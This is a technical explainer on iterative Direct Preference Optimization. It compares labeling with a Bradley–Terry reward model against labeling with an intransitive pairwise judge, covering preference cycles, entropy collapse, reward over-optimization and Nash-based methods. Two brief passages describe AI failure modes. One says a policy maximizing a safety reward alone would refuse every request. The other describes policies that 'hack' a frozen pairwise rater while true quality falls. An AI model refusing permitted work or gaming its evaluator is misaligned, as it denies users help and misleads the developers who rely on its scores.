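# Iterative DPO Labeled by a Bradley–Terry Reward Model or by an Intransitive Pairwise Judge

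## The two training loops and what a preference cycle is

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. A person or a machine reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won. Developers use comparisons because human raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024). An older method of training on comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues replaced both stages with one classification loss on the language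 model itself in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

Their recipe runs once, over a fixed set of comparisons. As the model trains, its answers drift away from the ones in that set, so the labels become less relevant to what it now writes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, observed this on a summarization task: the win rate of one-shot DPO against the starting model fell sharply at around training step 3,500, while a version that kept collecting labels on fresh answers continued to improve. In iterative DPO, the model writes answers, a labeler compares them, the model trains on the result, and the process repeats. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, developed one such version for online training.

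Each round's new answers need new labels, often tens of thousands of them, and few groups can pay people to label that many. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists the model itself and any stronger model as alternatives to human annotators. Machine labelers come in two basic types. A scalar reward model gives each answer a number, and the answer with the higher number is preferred. A pairwise judge takes both answers together and returns the probability that one is better than the other. Numbers always put the answers in a consistent order, but a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

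### One round of iterative DPO

A round starts with a frozen copy of the current model. The model, which researchers call a policy and write as $\pi$, assigns each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over answers $y$. The frozen policy $\pi_t$ generates two or more answers to each prompt in a batch. In the pipeline that *MaPPO* (2025) describes, the developer divides the prompts into equal subsets and uses one per round. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts.

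The labeler then turns the answers into pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. If a prompt has two answers, the labeler picks the winner. If it has more, the textbook method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to score them all with a reward model and pair the highest with the lowest. Dong and colleagues did this with eight answers per prompt and dropped any pair whose two answers were identical.

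The policy now trains on the pairs by minimizing the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labeled pairs, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$ stays fixed during the round. The loss falls as the winner's probability ratio, $\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$, increases relative to the loser's.

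The loss is derived from an objective that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference (a measure of how much the two distributions differ). A small $\beta$ therefore puts only a small penalty on moving away from the reference. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the labeler prefers the first 80% of the time. At the exact minimum of the loss with $\beta = 1$, the odds of writing the first answer rather than the second are 4 times what they were under the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Dong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used, they are $4^{10}$ times as high, or about a million. Training moves the policy toward that minimum, but real runs take a limited number of small steps and may stop far short of it.

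The last step is to choose the reference for the next round, and practice varies. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the latest policy as the typical choice, which changes the objective every round. Dong and colleagues instead kept their starting model, which they had fine-tuned on example answers, as the reference throughout, even though each round's training started from the previous round's weights.

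Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, put these choices on two dials. The reference refresh $\alpha$ sets how far the reference follows the policy, and the on-policy share $\lambda$ sets how many of the compared answers come from the latest policy:

$$\pi_{\rm ref}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\rm ref}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

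At $\alpha = 0$ the reference stays fixed, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is always the latest policy. The compared answers are drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu_t$, and $\pi_0$ is a fixed source, such as a frozen earlier model. The loop of Guo and colleagues has $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. The iterative DPO baseline in *REBEL* (2024) draws both answers from the latest policy and makes each update relative to that policy, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The loop of Dong and colleagues does not fit this scheme exactly. It retrains on the pairs from all earlier rounds, so its data come from several old policies. It also pairs the best and worst of eight answers, whereas Chen and colleagues assume two answers drawn independently from $\mu_t$.

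Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the coefficient in the loss above, so their warnings about a large $\beta$ apply to a small $\beta$ in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues.

### Why scores cannot form a cycle

Reward models rest on an assumption about where preferences come from, the Bradley–Terry (BT) model of 1952. Each answer $i$ has a hidden reward $r_i$, and the probability that a labeler prefers $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference:

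$$P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

To train a reward model, developers choose the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable under this formula.

A rearrangement shows what the formula rules out. The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and under the BT model, as Ye, Xiong and colleagues note in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), they equal the reward difference exactly. Go around any three answers and add them up:

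$$\log\frac{P_{12}}{P_{21}} + \log\frac{P_{23}}{P_{32}} + \log\frac{P_{31}}{P_{13}} = (r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0$$

The sum (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) is zero because every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answer 1 beats answer 2 more than half the time, the first difference is positive, and likewise for 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. Three positive numbers cannot sum to zero, so the model cannot represent a preference cycle. A larger network or more data would not change this, because the restriction comes from giving each answer a single number.

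The BT model also requires more than the absence of cycles. If 1 beats 2 with probability 80% and 2 beats 3 with probability 80%, then 1 must beat 3 with probability 16/17, about 94%. If a labeler puts that last figure at 70%, the ranking is still consistent, but the probabilities don't fit the model. So a poor BT fit is not by itself evidence of a cycle. Some set of rewards reproduces all the probabilities if and only if the zero-sum condition holds around every triangle of answers.

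### The pairwise judge and a three-answer example

A pairwise judge does not have this restriction. For one prompt and $K$ candidate answers, a $K \times K$ matrix $P$ fully describes its preferences, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. The diagonal entries are 1/2, and $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$ because one of the two answers must win. $P_{13}$ can be any probability, regardless of $P_{12}$ and $P_{23}$. Ye and colleagues call this object a general preference oracle, and it includes the BT model as a special case.

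In practice the judge is a language model. Dong and colleagues trained one to read a prompt with two responses, labeled A and B, and output the letter of the better response. The relative probability of the two letters gives $P_{ij}$. Such judges tend to favor the response in a particular position, which would break the rule that $P_{ij}$ and $P_{ji}$ sum to 1. Guo and colleagues restore the rule by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the scores.

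The smallest possible cycle has three answers. Chen and colleagues analyze the case where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability $1/2 + a$. The cycle margin $a$ measures how pronounced the cycle is: 0 means indifference, and values near 1/2 mean near-certain verdicts. With $a = 0.3$ the matrix is:

| Probability that the row answer wins | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
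| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Answer 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each link of the cycle has log-odds of $\log 4$, about 1.39, so the log-odds around the triangle sum to about 4.16, but the BT model requires them to sum to 0. The cycle has no Condorcet winner, which in voting theory is an option that beats every other option head to head.

A preference cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers 1, 2, 3, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Ye and colleagues regard intransitivity as most pronounced in preferences pooled across diverse groups. However, any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so pooling consistent annotators can't raise the average win rate around the cycle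 above two thirds. An 80% cycle needs a judge whose own preferences are circular, such as one that weighs accuracy in one comparison and brevity in the next, so the example serves more as a stress test than as a description of a typical dataset.

In the theory, the judge's label is random, and answer 1 beats answer 2 in 80% of labels. If the loop instead always records the judge's favorite as the winner, answer 1 wins every time, and the 80% cycle becomes a 100% cycle in the training data.

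### Three labelers and one loss

Published loops differ in how their labels reach the policy, and it is easy to run three arrangements together.

With a frozen reward model, the developer fits the scores once, before the loop begins, and uses them in every round, as in the practical algorithm of Dong and colleagues. The labels can never form a cycle, even if the original comparisons did. Guo and colleagues object that the reward model learned from answers other systems wrote but must grade answers from a policy that is moving away from them. DPO also uses the rewards only to determine which answer is preferred and ignores the size of the gap, as *REBEL* notes of its baseline.

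A refitted reward model is trained afresh each round, with new comparisons from people or a judge. The theoretical algorithm of Dong and colleagues works this way. In each round, it finds the BT reward that best fits all the comparisons so far, computes the best policy for that reward, samples from it, and sends the new pairs to the preference oracle for labels. The scores within one round still cannot cycle, but they can change from one round to the next as the sampled answers change.

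The remaining arrangement leaves out the reward model and queries the judge directly. Guo and colleagues sampled two answers from the policy, had a larger language model choose between them, and updated the policy on the choice. If the judge's preferences contain a cycle, the training pairs contain it too. Cycles are possible because the judge compares answers in pairs. A language model that grades each answer separately from 1 to 10 is a scalar labeler, so its grades cannot form a cycle.

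Querying the judge directly does not free the loop from the BT assumption, because the DPO loss also relies on it. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has the form $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward and substituted the result into the BT formula, where the unknown normalizing constant cancels. This gives the DPO loss, and they describe the procedure as "equivalent to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model". Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out the same substitution in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, but argue that its link to RLHF holds only under conditions on the reference policy.

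Chen and colleagues write the loss for an arbitrary matrix $P$, which makes the point visible. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues it is

$$-\sum_{i,j} \mu_i\,\mu_j\,P_{ij}\,\log\sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{{\rm ref},i}}$$

The labels come from $P$, which can contain cycles, but the policy is represented by a single score $s_i$ per answer. Each round of a judge-labeled loop therefore fits scalar scores to the judge's verdicts, and the next policy is the reference multiplied by $\exp(s_i/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A loop with a frozen reward model applies the same ordering of answers in every round, whereas the judge-labeled loop fits new scores each round to the answers the current policy writes.

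Two questions about the choice of labeler remain. The first is what the judge-labeled loop converges to, if it converges at all. Because there is no best answer, a natural target is a Nash policy, a mixture of answers that no other policy beats more than half the time under the judge, but the DPO loss is not defined in terms of one. The second is whether a reward model hides cycles or resolves them. A reward model fitted to the three-answer example must give each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce the table. Removing the cycle loses information if it reflects what people want, but may be an improvement if the judge made an error.

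## The case for labeling with a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model gives the training loop a fixed goal, which is the first argument for using one. Xiong and colleagues assume that every answer has a true reward and that people choose between answers as the BT model describes. The goal is then the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward, with the starting model as the reference. *RLHF Workflow*, by Dong and colleagues, builds its recipe around the same goal.

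Xiong and colleagues treat the KL penalty as part of the goal because reward alone is a poor target. They point out that a model that only maximized a safety reward would tend to refuse every request, and one that maximized an imperfect reward would repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. With the penalty, the best policy produces a range of answers, with good ones more likely.

### The target under a frozen reward

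For one prompt, a little algebra shows why the best policy has the exponential form behind the DPO loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

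Suppose a frozen reward model labels pairs at random, preferring $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. These labels fit the BT model exactly, so the scores that minimize the DPO loss differ by exactly $r_i - r_j$, regardless of which answers the loop tends to sample. If the reference is also fixed, every round has the same exact solution $\pi^*$, because that solution doesn't depend on the current policy. An idealized loop therefore reaches $\pi^*$ in the first round and stays there.

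In practice, loops still gain from several rounds, because a finite sample from the starting model contains few of the answers that are likely under the target. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with rejection sampling, which draws from the target by generating answers from the starting model and discarding most of them. If the best answer scores 1 point above a typical one and $\beta = 0.1$, the method keeps about 0.00004 of its samples. If it instead lowers $\beta$ gradually over eleven stages, sampling each time from the previous stage's policy, it keeps more than a third at every stage.

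Xiong and colleagues also prove that an online version of the loop finds a near-optimal policy. One policy follows the current reward estimate, a second explores answers where the estimate is uncertain, and people compare their answers. If the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the answer, some round's policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible objective value after roughly $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the range of the reward. The bound does not depend on the size of the language model. They see an advantage in fitting a separate reward model because judging whether an answer is polite takes a much simpler model than writing the answer.

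The proof assumes that human comparisons follow the BT model and that developers refit the reward model each round. If the reward model is frozen, the target stays fixed, but the proof no longer guarantees that the target is good. The experiments don't test the BT assumption, because Xiong and colleagues replaced human labelers with UltraRM-13B, a scalar reward model whose labels cannot contain a cycle.

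Published loops also label pairs differently from the idealized loop. Dong and colleagues always record the higher-scoring answer as the winner, even when the two scores are close. With these labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the fitted scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In the limit, the policy puts all its probability on the top-scored answer, however large $\beta$ is and even if the reference never changes. The ordering of the answers is stable, but how far a real policy moves depends on when training stops.

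### What refreshing the reference changes

If each round takes the latest policy as its reference, the target moves. With random BT labels, every round multiplies the previous policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales it, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T \propto \pi_0\,\exp(T\,r/\beta).$$

A single round with the smaller coefficient $\beta/T$ would give the same policy. The penalty limits how much the policy changes in each round, but the changes accumulate. Xiong and colleagues object that such a loop in effect maximizes the reward with no penalty, and they keep the starting model as the reference throughout.

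If two answers' rewards differ by 0.3, a labeler under the BT model prefers the better one only 57% of the time. Yet with $\beta = 0.1$, one round multiplies the policy's odds of writing the better answer rather than the worse one by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20. The table gives the probability that the policy writes the better answer when it writes one of the two.

| Rounds | Even start, fixed reference | Even start, refreshed reference | 1,000 to 1 against, fixed reference | 1,000 to 1 against, refreshed reference |
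|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 2.0% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.99% | 2.0% | 89.0% |

The last two columns show why refreshing the reference model is attractive. If the starting model rarely writes the better answer, that answer's probability stays at 2% indefinitely with a fixed reference but rises to 89% in three rounds with a refreshed one. But refreshing also turns a 57% preference into near certainty.

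With a partial refresh ($\alpha$ below 1), the log-odds between two answers settle at their value under the fixed reference plus $(r_i - r_j)/(\beta(1-\alpha))$, the same result as a single round with coefficient $\beta(1-\alpha)$. In the example, the odds end up about 400 times their reference value at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about ten trillion times at $\alpha = 0.9$.

### Entropy collapse

Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of concentration does not require exact BT preferences. Their theorem assumes strong transitivity, which means that the answers can be ranked so that the preference between any two is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and any answer ranked in between. Every BT reward satisfies this. The theorem also assumes a strictness condition, which a BT reward meets whenever no two answers tie.

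They prove the main theorem for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss where DPO uses a logistic one. IPO has an exact solution, in which an answer's average win rate against answers drawn from $\mu$ plays the role of its reward. If $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the top-ranked answer tends to 1, and the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out it is, tends to 0. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both below 1, the probability of the top answer eventually stays above

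$$1 - \left(\exp\left(\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\right) - 1\right)^{-1}$$

with $\beta$ converted to the notation of Rafailov and colleagues. To get $\delta$, take the smallest difference in average win rate between neighbors in the ranking, measured against the fixed source $\pi_0$, and multiply it by $1-\lambda$. Collapse therefore becomes more severe as $\beta$ shrinks and as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

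The bound is loose. For three answers spaced 0.3 apart in reward, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a uniform source, it guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.87. IPO also takes smaller steps than DPO. With uniform sampling, one round of IPO roughly doubles the odds of the best answer over the second-best, while one round of DPO multiplies them by 20.

For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove a counterpart. Full refreshing again drives the entropy to zero. With $\alpha$ below 1, the top answer's probability eventually exceeds $1 - 1/(e^c - 1)$, where

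$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\kappa + \frac{4\delta}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

and $\kappa$ is the smallest log-odds between neighbors in the ranking under the fixed reference. The result requires $c$ to be positive. A reference that favors weaker answers makes $\kappa$ negative and weakens the bound, but a small enough $\beta(1-\alpha)$ overwhelms it.

Chen and colleagues list a larger on-policy share $\lambda$ among the causes of collapse, but their bounds do not show that it is one. The IPO bound contains $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ once each, so the guarantee is strongest at $\lambda = 0.5$ and disappears as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The DPO bound depends on $\lambda$ only through $1-\lambda$. When labels are sampled from a frozen BT reward, $\lambda$ has no effect on the exact solution.

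Chen and colleagues' entropy experiment applies the update formulas to preference matrices and trains no language model. They built the matrices from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset that scores answers on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. They took four answers to each prompt, picked an attribute at random for each pair of answers, and used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of the 7,497 resulting matrices, 4,924 were strongly transitive. They ran 3,000 rounds of IPO on each strongly transitive matrix, starting from a uniform policy, and ran parallel simulations for DPO.

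A higher $\alpha$ and a smaller $\beta$ both lowered the final entropy toward zero, and $\beta$ had the larger effect for DPO. Near the settings where collapse began, the results varied widely between matrices, so no single setting is the threshold for every prompt. Raising $\lambda$ increased the final entropy slightly under both methods, the opposite of what the paper's main text suggests.

A pairwise judge causes the same collapse on any prompt where its preferences are strongly transitive, but a reward model imposes strong transitivity on every prompt, including any where the original comparisons formed a cycle. If the top-scored answer is the best one, the collapse mainly reduces the variety of answers.

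### Over-optimization of a frozen reward

If the reward model gives its top score to an answer that isn't the best, the loop converges on that answer just as reliably. The reward in the target formula is only the reward model's estimate, so the formula exponentiates any error in that estimate. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an answer by 0.3 makes its odds 20 times what they would be under the true reward. After three rounds with a refreshed reference, the factor is about 8,000.

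The learned reward's errors also tend to grow as training proceeds. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a curve adapted from Gao and colleagues (2023), in which the learned reward tracks the true reward early in training, then diverges from it as the policy moves away from the answers in the training set.

When the dataset is fixed, Xiong and colleagues use pessimism, which means subtracting from each score an estimate of its uncertainty. Nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models, averaged their scores, and subtracted a multiple of the variance. This substantially reduced over-optimization in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several sampled answers, but it can't catch an error that all five models share. Refitting the reward model on comparisons of new answers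 can catch such an error, though the training target then changes from round to round.

Switching to a pairwise labeler does not prevent over-optimization if that labeler is also frozen. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran iterative DPO with PairRM, a fixed model that compares answers in pairs, and used GPT-4 as a second evaluator to check for over-optimization. They counted a policy as "hacked" if its PairRM rating rose while its GPT-4 rating fell.

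### Cost, auditing and label noise

Reward models take little compute to query. To rank $K$ answers, a reward model produces $K$ scores, whereas a judge that compares every pair needs $K(K-1)/2$ calls, or twice as many if each pair is run in both orders to cancel position bias. Dong and colleagues sampled eight answers for each of 60,000 prompts. Ranking them takes 8 scores per prompt with a reward model and 28 or 56 comparisons with a judge, for a total of 480,000 scores or about 1.7 or 3.4 million comparisons, and each comparison processes two answers.

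DPO does not need a full ranking, though. It can train on one labeled pair per prompt, and labeling two sampled answers takes one or two calls to a judge, or two scores from a reward model. Yang and colleagues got some of the benefit of a larger sample without the extra labels by generating eight answers, using the policy's probability ratios to choose one pair, and sending only that pair to the labeler. Training on pairs with the smallest gap in those ratios produced better models than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with the largest gap produced worse ones. The gaps came from the policy, not the labeler, so the result is not direct evidence against pairing the best-scored answer with the worst.

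Newer preference models further weaken the argument based on compute. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes a score and a short vector for each answer. The log-odds that one answer is preferred to another are a weighted sum of the difference in their scores and a term computed from their vectors, which can represent cycles. The compute needed to run the network still grows in proportion to $K$.

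The same paper gives a recent argument for keeping a scalar score in the labeler. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector length, there are cycles for which an earlier model that used only vectors cannot represent an answer that beats every member. Adding a separate score solves this, because a high enough score puts the dominant answer above the whole cycle.

A frozen reward model also gives auditors a single ranking to inspect. They can sort thousands of answers to a prompt, read the top and the bottom, check whether longer answers score higher, and compare an answer from the third round with one from the first on the same scale. With a pairwise judge, an answer's rank depends on which answers it is compared against. The reward model's raw scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts, however, because BT training determines only the differences between answers to the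 same prompt. The ranking is consistent by construction, so its consistency is no evidence that the people behind the labels agreed.

The last practical argument is that a reward model fitted to many comparisons averages out labeling errors. Suppose a labeler ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 but gets each comparison right only with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the labeler judges each pair once, the labels form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 24% at $p = 0.6$, even though the labeler's underlying preferences contain no cycle. Xiong and colleagues also point to methods that improve a policy by labeling new answers with a learned reward, without further human labels. They suggest that a reward model may need fewer comparisons than a policy to classify preferences accurately.

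Averaging helps only with errors that point in different directions. If annotators favor long answers regardless of quality, more comparisons will reinforce the reward model's bias toward length, and a frozen model will apply that bias in every round. The judge-labeled loop also averages over noise, because DPO fits one score per answer to all of the judge's labels. A separate reward model's advantage in averaging out noise therefore depends on whether it needs fewer comparisons to learn than the policy does. Xiong and colleagues offer this as a reasonable hypothesis with some empirical support.

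## The case for labeling with a pairwise judge

A scalar reward gives training a stable target, but only by assuming that preferences form a consistent ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) drop that assumption. Both papers argue that pooling many people's choices in a preference dataset can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) presents a three-answer cycle as the canonical violation of the BT assumption. If every answer loses to some other answer, there is no best answer for training to aim for, so both 2023 and 2024 papers aim for a policy that no rival policy beats.

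Swamy and colleagues think preferences are unlikely to be transitive across a large population of raters, and they cite high rates of disagreement between annotators as evidence that few answers please everyone. But raters can disagree without their combined preferences forming a cycle. For example, a BT reward can exactly fit a 60/40 split between two answers.

### The preference game

Suppose two policies each answer the same prompt and the judge compares the two answers. The probability that policy $\pi$ wins is

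$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{i,j} \pi_i\,\pi'_j\,P_{ij}.$$

In the preference game, one player chooses $\pi$ and receives this win rate, and the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives the remainder. Munos and colleagues define the target as the policy with the highest worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees a win rate of at least half against any rival, however cyclic the judge's preferences are. No policy can guarantee more, because a rival could copy it and win half the time. If both players use such a policy, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Voting theorists call this kind of policy the Minimax Winner.

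In the three-answer example, a policy that always writes answer 1 loses 80% of its comparisons to one that always writes answer 3. To find the Nash policy, take each answer's win rate against a policy $\pi$:

$$P(1 \succ \pi) = \tfrac12 + a(\pi_2 - \pi_3), \quad P(2 \succ \pi) = \tfrac12 + a(\pi_3 - \pi_1), \quad P(3 \succ \pi) = \tfrac12 + a(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

The three win rates average 1/2. Unless all three are equal, one answer's win rate exceeds 1/2, and a rival policy that always outputs that answer beats $\pi$. The win rates are equal only when $\pi_1 = \pi_2 = \pi_3$, so the unique Nash policy gives each answer probability 1/3, regardless of the cycle margin.

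The mixture is uneven if the margins differ. Suppose 1 beats 2 with probability 60%, while 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 with probability 70%. The Nash policy then splits 40/40/20 across answers 1, 2 and 3. Swamy and colleagues use a mixture of this shape to prove that reward-based RLHF and DPO can miss the Nash policy. They argue that, with a uniform reference, maximizing a scalar reward leads to one answer or to an even split among two or all three. Their argument leaves out the KL penalty. With that penalty, some reward would produce the 40/40/20 mixture, because $\pi_{\rm ref}\exp(r/\beta)$ can take any shape, but fitting a BT model to the comparisons need not yield that reward.

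When a Condorcet winner exists, the Nash policy is to write it every time. That answer beats every other answer in more than half of their comparisons, so any policy that sometimes writes something else loses to it. The pairwise approach therefore gives up nothing on prompts with a clear favorite. If the preferences come from a BT reward and one answer has the highest reward, both approaches select that answer when there is no KL penalty.

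Win rates between policies can cycle even when preferences between answers do not. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the larger number. One policy picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9, a second among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 5/9 of the time. The Nash policy is still to always answer 9. A cycle among trained models is therefore not evidence that preferences between their answers cycle.

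### Adding a penalty toward the reference

The game so far lets a policy move any distance from the starting model. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty because a learned judge is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and because developers may want to stay near a policy they know is safe. With a fixed reference and a coefficient $\tau$, the payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

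The penalty also settles which Nash policy to aim for. If the judge is indifferent between all answers, every policy is a Nash policy of the original game. The regularized game always has exactly one, because the KL term makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy. The best reply to a rival has the same exponential form as the best policy under a reward, with win rate in place of reward. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

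$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)}{\tau}\right)$$

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers in the 80% cycle probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\tau = 0.1$, the regularized Nash policy gives them probabilities of about 51%, 19% and 30%. With $\tau = 0.01$, it is close to uniform, at 35%, 31% and 34%.

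This gives the pairwise approach a target as fixed as the one a frozen reward provides. Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee for online training similar to Xiong and colleagues', but without the BT assumption. A second policy again explores, but the first is now the Nash policy for the current estimate of the judge. At least one round produces a policy whose worst-case payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the Nash policy's, using a number of comparisons that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the developer can compute the exact Nash policy for any estimated judge. Ye and colleagues approximated that step in their experiments with a version of IPO trained on the policy's own answers.

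### From the game to iterative DPO

Swamy and colleagues show that training one model is enough to solve the two-player game. Training two models against each other takes more compute and is often unstable. The game is symmetric, so two players that start from the same policy and follow the same update rule stay identical. A single policy can therefore train on comparisons among its own answers, as it already does in iterative DPO.

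Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, turn this into a DPO-like update. In round $t$, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) defines the reward of an answer as its win rate against the current policy:

$$r_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t) = \sum_j \pi_t(j)\,P_{yj}$$

The next policy should win as often as possible against the current one without moving too far from it. It maximizes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_t(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

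This is the KL-penalized reward objective with the latest policy as the reference, so its solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp(r_t(y)/\beta)}{Z_t}.$$

As in DPO, the normalizing constant $Z_t$ cancels when two answers are compared: if $s_i = \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{t,i})$, then $s_i - s_j$ should equal $r_t(i) - r_t(j)$. DNO trains the policy to match the two differences with the loss

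$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\Big[\sigma\big(r_t(i) - r_t(j)\big)\log\sigma(s_i - s_j) + \sigma\big(r_t(j) - r_t(i)\big)\log\sigma(s_j - s_i)\Big].$$

Iterative DPO with a fully refreshed reference ($\alpha = 1$) has the same loss except that $P_{ij}$ and $P_{ji}$ replace the two target probabilities. DPO's target is the judge's preference probability for the pair, while DNO's target depends on how often each answer beats the policy's answers. In the three-answer cycle, the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 80%, so DPO's target is 80%. If the policy is uniform over the cycle, both answers win half their comparisons against it, so DNO's target is 50%.

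The two methods also take steps of different sizes. In the earlier two-answer example, an exact DPO step at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about a million. The DNO rewards differ by only 0.3, so an exact DNO step multiplies the odds by about 20. DNO's exact update has the same form as the IPO update that Chen and colleagues study, with both the reference and the sampled answers taken from the latest policy.

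Rosset and colleagues' practical version is even closer to iterative DPO, because it ranks sampled answers by win rate and then applies the ordinary DPO loss to selected pairs. Swamy and colleagues suggest that iterative DPO itself may find a Nash policy on average if it labels fresh answers often enough, but they do not prove this for DPO.

### What the guarantee covers

If every update is exact and the steps are suitably small, the average iterate of DNO converges to a Nash policy of the game without the fixed-reference penalty. The proof uses the update's no-regret property, which means that over many rounds the policy's average payoff falls short of the best fixed answer's by an amount that shrinks to zero. A policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so no fixed answer can have averaged much more than half against the sequence of policies. That average is also the answer's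 win rate against the uniform mixture of the policies, so no rival beats the mixture by much.

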